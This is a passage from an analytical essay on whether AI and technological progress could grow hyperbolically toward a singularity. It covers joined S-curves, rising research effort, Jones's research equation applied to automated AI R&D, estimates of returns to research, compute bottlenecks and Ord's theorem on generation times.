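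The study is therefore good evidence that progress in information technology sped up over the 20th century, but weak evidence that it followed a hyperbola. Nagy and colleagues warn that a curve fitted to past performance may not predict future performance.

The study's data end in the early 2000s, so we can now check whether the acceleration continued. The fastest machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers performed 60 billion calculations per second in June 1993 and 34 million billion in June 2013, doubling in just over a year on average. By November 2024 the record was 1.7 billion billion, and the doubling time since 2013 had lengthened to two years. Growth in computing per dollar has slowed too. Kurzweil estimated that it was doubling every year at the turn of the century, but for graphics chips, which run most AI, it has since doubled only about every two to two and a half years. The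 Top500 list leaves out the private clusters on which companies train AI, and a graphics chip is not the same product as a computer of the 1990s. Still, none of the study's accelerating curves predicts a slowdown.

*Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports superexponential growth outside computing, in small arms over some 800 years. The paper combines several attributes of a weapon into one measure, using a formula derived from the historical data by looking for one that gives a regular trend. The energy of the arrow or bullet, a more obvious measure, shows neither exponential nor superexponential growth. With that much freedom in choosing the measure, the smooth curve is weak evidence of how fast weapons improved.

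### Joining S-curves together

Kurzweil explains the long record of computing as a series of S-curves. By the time one kind of machine levels off, engineers have developed its successor. He claims that the joined curve accelerates even though every piece of it flattens. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) gives a similar account and adds that the Great Depression and the world wars did not meaningfully change the long-term trend. *What Next?*, a list of research goals for computing from 1999, credits the industry with a century of inventions that overcame barriers, but warns that exponential growth can't go on forever.

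Joined S-curves can make almost any shape. If each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and a successor takes over every ten years, the joined curve is roughly exponential, growing tenfold per decade. If successors with the same tenfold gains arrive after 10 years, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, infinitely many fit into 20 years and the joined curve follows a hyperbola. If they keep arriving every ten years but raise the ceiling tenfold, then fourfold, then twofold, growth slows. Kurzweil's conclusion therefore depends on how soon successors arrive and how much better they are, which the S-curves themselves don't determine.

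For computers, Kurzweil lists electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The first four succeeded one another within about 70 years. Integrated circuits have dominated for nearly 60, and the three-dimensional molecular computing that he expected to follow has not replaced them. A defender of his pattern could count changes within integrated circuits, such as the move to several processors per chip, as new S-curves. The pattern would then hold, but only because whoever compiles the list is free to decide what counts, as with Kurzweil's milestones.

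A new S-curve needs customers as well as an invention, and in aviation the series of S-curves stopped for lack of customers. Propeller aircraft with piston engines reached 755 km/h in 1939, and 50 years later their record was only 850 km/h. By then jets had taken over and raised the overall record to 3,530 km/h. The American X-15, a rocket-powered aircraft, flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, but hardly anyone had a use for an aircraft like that.

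### Rising effort behind a straight line

A straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't show how many people it took to keep it straight. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, counted them. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at about the same rate, so each researcher now contributes less than an eighteenth as much to that rate as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found rising research effort and falling research productivity in other industries, products and firms.

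Company planning helps explain why growth stayed so steady. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* argues that engineers usually set each goal as a percentage improvement on the current level, and a series of equal percentage steps is an exponential. When the next step gets harder, a company that wants to stay on schedule hires more people. Managers therefore partly choose the constant growth rate, and it can last only as long as they can afford the extra staff.

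Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the research, objects that there is no reason to treat exponential growth as the normal case. It calculates that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, through 25 doublings. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a much bigger step than going from one to two, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "harder to find", which makes sense only if we measure progress in percentages. But maintaining a constant percentage growth rate still requires more and more researchers.

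If we spread the 18-fold increase evenly over those 25 doublings, each doubling took about 12% more researchers than the one before. If chip companies had stopped hiring after a doubling that took two years, and the same staff had needed 12% longer for each new doubling, the next ten would have taken 40 years instead of 20. So anyone who extrapolates a steady exponential also assumes, usually without saying so, that the effort behind it will keep growing.

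### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use past technologies as a guide to predict that AI will transform the economy, but over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish invention (developing new AI methods), innovation (turning those methods into products) and adoption (people and organisations starting to use the products). Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, gives an example from legal work. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool spreads only when law firms agree to use it.

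Each stage has its own speed limit. Power stations were selling electricity in the 1880s, but electric motors didn't supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. The large gains came after owners redesigned their factories, giving each machine its own motor instead of driving them all from a central shaft. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites early figures for AI that fit this pattern. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. He also recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising.

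Most of this argument concerns AI's effects, so it doesn't imply a limit on capability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". The range of tasks AI can do could grow hyperbolically for years while the share of work it actually does follows a slow S-curve.

Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back invention. He thinks AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. This seems right for driving and much office work, where people learn what goes wrong only through experience, but it is less persuasive for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers without waiting for feedback from customers.

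### The reply that AI can do research

People did the research that improved these technologies, from solar panels to computer chips. Engineers use computers to design chips, but Bloom and colleagues' figures show that they still needed many more people than before. AI, however, might do the research that improves it. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Clark writes that developers may soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor.

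Each doubling of chip density took 12% more researchers than the one before. If those researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling of density would also have doubled their number. The work would have grown by 12% while the workforce grew by 100%, so each doubling would have taken only 56% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many would fit into about four and a half years. Density would therefore grow hyperbolically, despite the same rise in difficulty that slows a fixed human staff.

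The thought experiment leaves out most of what chip-making requires. It assumes that new chips are available as soon as they are designed, but a new factory takes years to build. It also assumes that twice as many programs do twice as much research, which is doubtful. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that a shortage of researchers and other inputs has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. If automation made researchers plentiful, dividing up the work could become the main constraint. AI research also has diminishing returns, and Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that its feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

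AI already does part of the work of its own development, which solar panels and aircraft never did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though it adds that AI can't yet develop its own successor and may never do so. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models recently made as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

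Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that many obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. By July 2026 their position allowed for an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement causes a break with the past. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) describes an intermediate possibility, in which automated research greatly speeds up AI progress but most of the public hardly notices.

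Software engineering is the closest precedent for automating research. In a note on Anthropic's data, Narayanan writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over every task that people can specify clearly. People would still do the work between those tasks, which is hard to specify, and that work would limit the pace. His prediction would be wrong if AI learned to do that work too. In Anthropic's chart, the share of work at the highest level of automation, which appears to mean full autonomy on a task, is still 0%.

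## The argument that automated AI research makes progress hyperbolic

New chips take years to design and manufacture, but an AI company can use a better program almost as soon as it has one. Most people who model an intelligence explosion therefore concentrate on software, meaning everything that improves AI except more or better hardware: algorithms, training methods, data and code. They argue that once AI systems do all the research on AI software, any improvement in the software also enlarges the research workforce, which then improves the software faster. If the difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't rise too quickly, growth is hyperbolic even with a fixed stock of computers.

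### From Jones's equation to a hyperbola

The models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1-β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually take λ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and need time to coordinate. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

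With a constant number of researchers, this is the growth equation with p = 1 - β, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones suggested that technology has nevertheless grown exponentially because the population has. Technology grows at a constant rate when L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and r is 0.5, technology improves by 2% a year.

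Now let AI supply the labour. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI software runs, so that when A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. If C is the available computing power, or compute, then

L = CA

and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ-β)

With C fixed, everything in front of A is constant, and we are left with the growth equation, where

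p = 1 + λ - β

This is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above 1. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same substitution decades ago in models of AI speeding up Moore's law. He adds that the AI researchers in such a model become more numerous but not more intelligent, so it describes a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was the better option.

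Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a computer that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software efficient enough for the computer to run two researchers. Suppose every further doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, so that r is 1.7. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into 8 months. If every doubling takes three times as many papers, r is 0.63, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, because there are twice as many researchers to do it.

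### An infinity after 16.7 months

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put numbers into the equation. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Eth and Davidson themselves. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r and p both about 1.39, and they assume that better software now doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. That is a growth rate of 15.4% a month, so the singularity comes at

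t* = 1/((p - 1) × growth rate) = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.7 months

after AI takes over the research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, point out that this depends on what the 4.5 months refers to. If it describes the pace at the start, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months, because growth is already speeding up, and the model reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the date is 19.0 months.

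Chan and colleagues conclude from their model that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that AI would advance as far in five weeks as it now does in a year. They don't forecast that progress will become infinite. They write that the model breaks down in the limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can operate only so fast.

This finite claim still depends on the equation holding until shortly before the singularity. On the curve that reaches infinity at 19.0 months, the tenfold speed-up comes at 17.1 months. By then the software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start, whereas a steady doubling every 4.5 months would have made it 14 times as efficient. So the forecast depends on λ and β staying roughly constant over a 370-fold improvement.

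The argument treats progress as smooth. Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times, more often as the software gets better. Randomness doesn't change the threshold at r = 1, but it makes the date of the singularity uncertain. If each improvement doubles the software, their formulas give a mean time of 19 months, with a standard deviation of about 7 months.

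### Estimating r

Nobody has observed fully automated research, so estimates of r come from human research. In Forethought's formulation, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. The usual measure of software efficiency is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI found, for instance, that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The usual measure of effort is the number of researchers or papers in the field. If efficiency doubles three times while total effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

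Forethought collected several such estimates by Epoch AI. The central value was 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Chan and colleagues use newer estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r for three areas of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

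The date is very sensitive to r. If β stays at 1.01, the model reaches infinity after 7 months when r is 1.9 and after 32 months when r is 1.2, and the wait grows without limit as r approaches 1. Li and colleagues show that if values of r just above 1 are possible, the expected wait is infinite, even assuming an explosion will happen. A forecaster could still give a median date, but not a meaningful average.

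The separate value of λ, 1.40, is odd because it implies that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, although Jones meant λ to capture the waste that comes with a larger workforce. A lower λ should come with a lower β, because when researchers and software both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio λ/β. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 makes β 0.72 and p 1.28, and moves the date from 16.7 months to about 23. Leaving β at 1.01 instead would put r just below 1 and eliminate the explosion, but that wouldn't be quite a fair correction.

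Forethought adjusts the historical estimates for what they leave out. Estimates of training efficiency exclude improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and don't fully capture new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission could as much as double r, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while hardware was growing rapidly and the model assumes that hardware stops growing. These adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range has the threshold in the middle.

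Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. If automation cut the doubling time to one month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Conversely, an explosion can stop early. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

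### Can AI replace the researchers?

The substitution L = CA assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, the loop is weaker. Suppose research effort equals AI labour to the power f times human labour to the power 1 - f, where f is the share of the work that AI does. With a fixed number of people, doubling AI labour multiplies effort by only 2^f, and growth is hyperbolic only if f × r is above 1. With an r of 1.39, f has to exceed 72%. Even this threshold is lenient, because in this formula plentiful AI labour partly makes up for scarce human labour. If some tasks require people and can't be skipped or shortened, those tasks limit the pace however high r is.

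AI's share of the work in AI research rose quickly in 2026. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI tracks how often its coding agents, AI programs that work through a task in many steps, finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

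None of these percentages measures f, which depends on how much each kind of work contributes to progress. OpenAI's figures also cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably ones they expected an agent to manage. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that agents worked on for four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

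METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, run outside the AI companies, in which participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The task has a clear score, and participants can test a change immediately.

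Inventing a new method is harder to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to devise a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique lets an AI system teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covers only one technique, and the comparison favours people, because most of researchers' ideas also fail and they publish the ones that succeed. But it does test the kind of work that AI would have to do in the hyperbolic growth model.

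Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous developer, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff see more of the newest systems, but they also have more incentive to believe in them. Since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the interviews are better evidence of what researchers disagree about than of how common each view is.

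Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an explosion, although they think newer systems are probably approaching that level. The derivation therefore describes a future condition. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the figures for October 2026 don't make that goal look absurd. However, even if AI completed every task that people had specified, the work between those tasks would remain, and Narayanan expects that work to limit the pace.

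### Do the returns hold up?

The model uses β to account for research getting harder as people use up the easy ideas, an effect Bloom and colleagues found for chips and other products. Sceptics often raise this effect as an objection, but diminishing returns stop the explosion only if they are steep enough to push r below 1. The objection therefore has to be about how steep they are, or about whether β stays the same.

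There must be some limit to what software can do on a given computer, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Forethought argues that the limit is unlikely to lie just above human ability. Humans are presumably the first species on Earth clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible. AI systems that match them will probably also have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses before adulthood, which leaves room for efficiency gains.

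That is a good reason to expect that software has a lot of room to improve, but r can fall well before software gets near the limit. The tenfold speed-up requires about 8.5 doublings. If r fell to 1 after four doublings, software would be 16 times as efficient, and progress would settle at about three times the starting pace. This would be a large change, but growth would no longer be hyperbolic.

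More efficient software may also not produce proportionally more research. The estimates of r use training efficiency, which determines how capable a system a company can train on given hardware, but the equation L = CA requires the efficiency with which finished systems run. Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable to assume that gains in training efficiency raise the effective number of researchers in proportion. If L grows only as A^0.7, for example, then p is 1 + 0.7λ - β, or 0.97 with their figures, and growth is slightly slower than exponential.

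The model could also err in the other direction by undervaluing increases in intelligence, because a vast number of mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one genius would have. Ho and Whitfill similarly point out that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world. They add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r. So there is no settled answer to what A should measure, and the choice affects the result.

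Jones's equation also gives absurd answers when the number of researchers jumps. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI took no more computing power to run than today's systems, OpenAI's existing computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in L makes progress about 16,000 times faster (1,000^1.4). Software that used to double every 4.5 months would then double every 12 minutes. The 16.7-month example avoids this only by assuming that automated research starts at today's pace.

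Ho and Whitfill trace the problem to the range in which economists have tested the equation. It was designed for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and it puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Even brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because some experiments take longer and some ideas depend on earlier results. This weakens the case for the hyperbola more than any particular estimate of r does. If the equation fails when L rises a thousandfold in a day, we have no strong reason to trust it when L rises 370-fold in 17 months.

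Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Companies can get around this shortage by training on problems with checkable answers. This approach suits AI research, because an agent can test whether a change makes training faster. AI might improve far more slowly at biology, where experiments are slow and their results are noisy.

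*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic's compute was growing over that period, while in the model it does not grow.

### Does fixed compute block the loop?

AI researchers need computers to run experiments as well as to think. If progress requires both, a million additional AI researchers might mostly be waiting for their turn on the same machines. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a parameter ρ. If thinking and compute count equally, the formula is

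research effort = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is above zero, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is below zero, the term with L approaches zero as L grows, so if compute stays fixed, effort can never exceed a fixed multiple of its starting level. If C and L both start at 1, that multiple is 2^(-1/ρ).

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers ρ = -0.2, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. This ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. The formula gives a 2-fold speed-up at ρ = -1, 4-fold at -0.5 and about 1,000-fold at -0.1. Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

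Any such ceiling rules out a finite-time singularity, because Jones's equation goes back to p = 1 - β once effort stops growing. Progress could still speed up dramatically. Even at a third of Davidson's ceiling, a year's advances would take about five weeks, as in Chan and colleagues' example.

At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling, but extra researchers add less to research effort. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on compute. In their simplest model, doubling the researchers without adding compute then raises effort by only 26%, and r falls to a third of its previous value, so their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6. The table shows how this changes the 16.7-month example, with software starting at 1 and growing at 15.4% a month in every column.

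| Months | Compute is no constraint (p = 1.39) | Exponential (p = 1) | Compute is two-thirds of the input (p = 0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 26 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 380 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 4,100 | 12 | 4.8 |
| 17 | infinite | 14 | 5.1 |

The same historical estimate of r thus gives either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on an assumption about experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers and compute can replace each other. Their baseline estimate favoured an explosion, because labour could substitute for compute easily enough. But the result depends on what counts as an experiment. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software explosion isn't possible, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

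One answer is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought observes that if researchers could train a model as large as GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This answer works if experiments of a fixed size remain informative, but not if they have to grow along with the largest models, because the efficiency gain makes those models bigger too.

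Automated researchers might also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties before training it, using models that took less than a thousandth as much compute. Automated researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failed runs early. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need little compute. However, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) draws on his team's research to argue that the changes that help the largest models most also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, experiments that use little compute would mostly find minor improvements.

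The historical record doesn't settle how much progress depends on compute, because researchers, compute and software all grew together. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but only modest ones at low levels, so researchers with a fixed stock of computers might have had little reason to adopt it. An estimate of r that credits such advances to researchers alone is too high for a world where compute doesn't grow. But compute per researcher has varied enormously over the history of AI without stopping progress, which makes a very low ceiling unlikely.

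### Software and hardware together

Compute probably won't stay fixed, and AI can work on chips too. According to Chan and colleagues, a model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) shows that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The model gives conditions under which research labour and economic output become infinite in finite time.

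Progress in software and hardware can reinforce each other. Suppose AI does all the research on both, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by hardware performance. The two values of r then add up, and growth is hyperbolic if the sum is above 1. If each had an r of 0.6, growth would slow over time if only one of them improved, but would be hyperbolic if both did.

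Hardware appears to have a high r. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that they may be too high. Moore's law has required about 12% more researchers for each doubling, which corresponds to an r of roughly 6. On these estimates, the combined hardware and software loop easily passes the threshold, even if fixed compute would have stopped software alone. But it would run much more slowly than the software loop because chip factories take years to build.

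### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments. A company could randomly give its researchers different compute budgets and record how many useful improvements each group finds. If groups with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many, the bottleneck argument would be much weaker. Other experiments could test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much of what people call software progress comes from better data.

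Chan and colleagues don't expect this to settle the question. Only a few companies can afford experiments at the largest scale, and even a precise estimate of r would be misleading if Jones's equation is the wrong model. Those companies already have some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers, since estimates of r depend on that split.

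## Why a fast feedback loop may never reach a singularity

The singularity at 16.7 months in the previous section comes from an equation that assumes instant feedback. If software becomes 1% more efficient at noon, the same computers do 1% more research from noon onwards. In practice, AI improves in rounds. Researchers must find a better method, train or modify a system, and put it to work before it can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and he shows that a singularity is possible only if this time shrinks towards zero. He also shows that even with instant feedback, growth can stay faster than exponential forever without becoming infinite.

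### Superexponential growth without an infinity

The growth equation makes the yearly gain proportional to a power of A. Ord lets it be any function f(A). The time A takes to climb from its starting value to infinity is then

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The integral adds up the time needed for each small gain, which is the size of the gain divided by f(A), the speed of growth at that level. The model has a singularity if the total is finite, but not if it is infinite, however steep the curve gets. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same test to work out when a singularity is impossible. Power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth all limit how fast an AI system can improve, and if they keep f(A) low enough, the total is infinite.

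The test is easier to picture in doublings. With p above 1, doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so they have a finite sum. Ord's main counterexample is

dA/dt = kA log A

Here the percentage growth rate is k log A, which rises by the same amount at every doubling. The doubling times shrink ever more slowly, roughly in the pattern 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In this pattern, the first 12,367 doublings take just over ten years in total. That total grows without limit as the doublings continue, so A never becomes infinite at a finite date.

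Suppose A starts at 10 and initially grows at 10% a year under this equation. It reaches 100 after 16 years, 10,000 after 32 and 100 million after 48, because its logarithm doubles every 16 years. By year 100 it is about 10^77, whereas a hyperbola with p = 1.1 and the same starting growth rate is infinite by then.

Ord thinks the equation could describe a real process. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others' findings spread, total output might grow as A log A. He later discovered that Kurzweil had proposed the same equation in 2003, partly because it avoids an infinity. But such cases occupy a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 is enough to restore the singularity, and if researchers duplicate one another's work or ideas get harder to find, growth can easily fall below this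 range. If improvement did not come in rounds, Ord would have considered these equations little more than a footnote.

### Finitely many finite gains

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also comes in rounds. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a continuous equation describes the howl well for most purposes, whereas a round of AI development can take months or years.

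Suppose each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and the number of digits roughly doubles each time. If a round takes three months, A reaches 3.3 million after 15 months. It will still be finite on every later date, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. In the matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, A becomes infinite after three months.

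Reaching infinity by a given date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date. Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times. Then A has a finite-time singularity exactly when both of these hold:

- the generation times have a finite sum;
- the gains add up without limit.

He calls the condition on the times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. The proof is short. If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. When both conditions hold, all the rounds finish within a finite time, and A passes every level before that time is up.

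Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If generation times are 1 month, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, they have no finite sum, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A would go to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after just over two months, a number with 620 digits. If instead the times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A, the times add up to about 101 months, and A becomes infinite at the end of them. Yet after 100 months A has gained only about 500, over more than 10^200 rounds. Whether a curve has a singularity is thus a poor guide to how much growth there will be by any date people might care about.

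The theorem also shows why to measure generation times as well as doubling times. When each round adds A², the fifth round multiplies A by about 1,800 in three months, an average doubling time of 8 days. In the sixth round, the average falls to 4 days. On a chart, doubling times would seem to be heading for zero, although every round still takes three months.

### Solomonoff's doublings

Ord illustrates shrinking generation times with an example that Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI takes over all the work of keeping Moore's law going. Each time computers double in speed, so do the AI researchers running on them, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes 6 months and so on, and infinitely many doublings would be complete by the end of year 4.

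Now suppose no doubling can take less than 3 months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to switch to a new design.

| Doubling | Time taken, no floor | Finished, no floor | Time taken, 3-month floor | Finished, 3-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | month 24 | 24 months | month 24 |
| 2nd | 12 months | month 36 | 12 months | month 36 |
| 3rd | 6 months | month 42 | 6 months | month 42 |
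| 4th | 3 months | month 45 | 3 months | month 45 |
| 5th | 6.5 weeks | month 46.5 | 3 months | month 48 |
| 10th | 34 hours | 34 hours before month 48 | 3 months | month 63 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes before month 48 | 3 months | month 93 |

The two versions are identical for 45 months. After that, computer speed in the version with the floor grows exponentially, doubling every three months, which is a 16-fold increase each year. At month 48, when speed in the original version becomes infinite, computers in the version with the floor are 32 times as fast as at the start. They pass a million times their starting speed in month 93. At the initial pace of one doubling every two years, that would have taken 40 years.

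A singularity can occur even if the time each generation of machines takes doesn't halve at every step. Moravec found that it is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first, because the generation times then add up to about 1.6 times the first one. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the sum of the generation times grows without limit, so no singularity occurs.

### What a rising growth rate can show

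In Ord's example of monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20%, 30% and so on, A grows as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. A increases about 1,300-fold after one year and 3 trillion-fold after two, but it never becomes infinite.

The first three readings count against a hyperbola. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before t*, so 1 divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line to zero at t*. Rates of 10% and 20% a month give 10 and 5, so the line would reach zero a month later. Growth would then be infinite, but the third reading is 30%. Monthly growth rates on a hyperbola would look more like 10%, 13%, 20% and 40%, and growth would become infinite a month after that.

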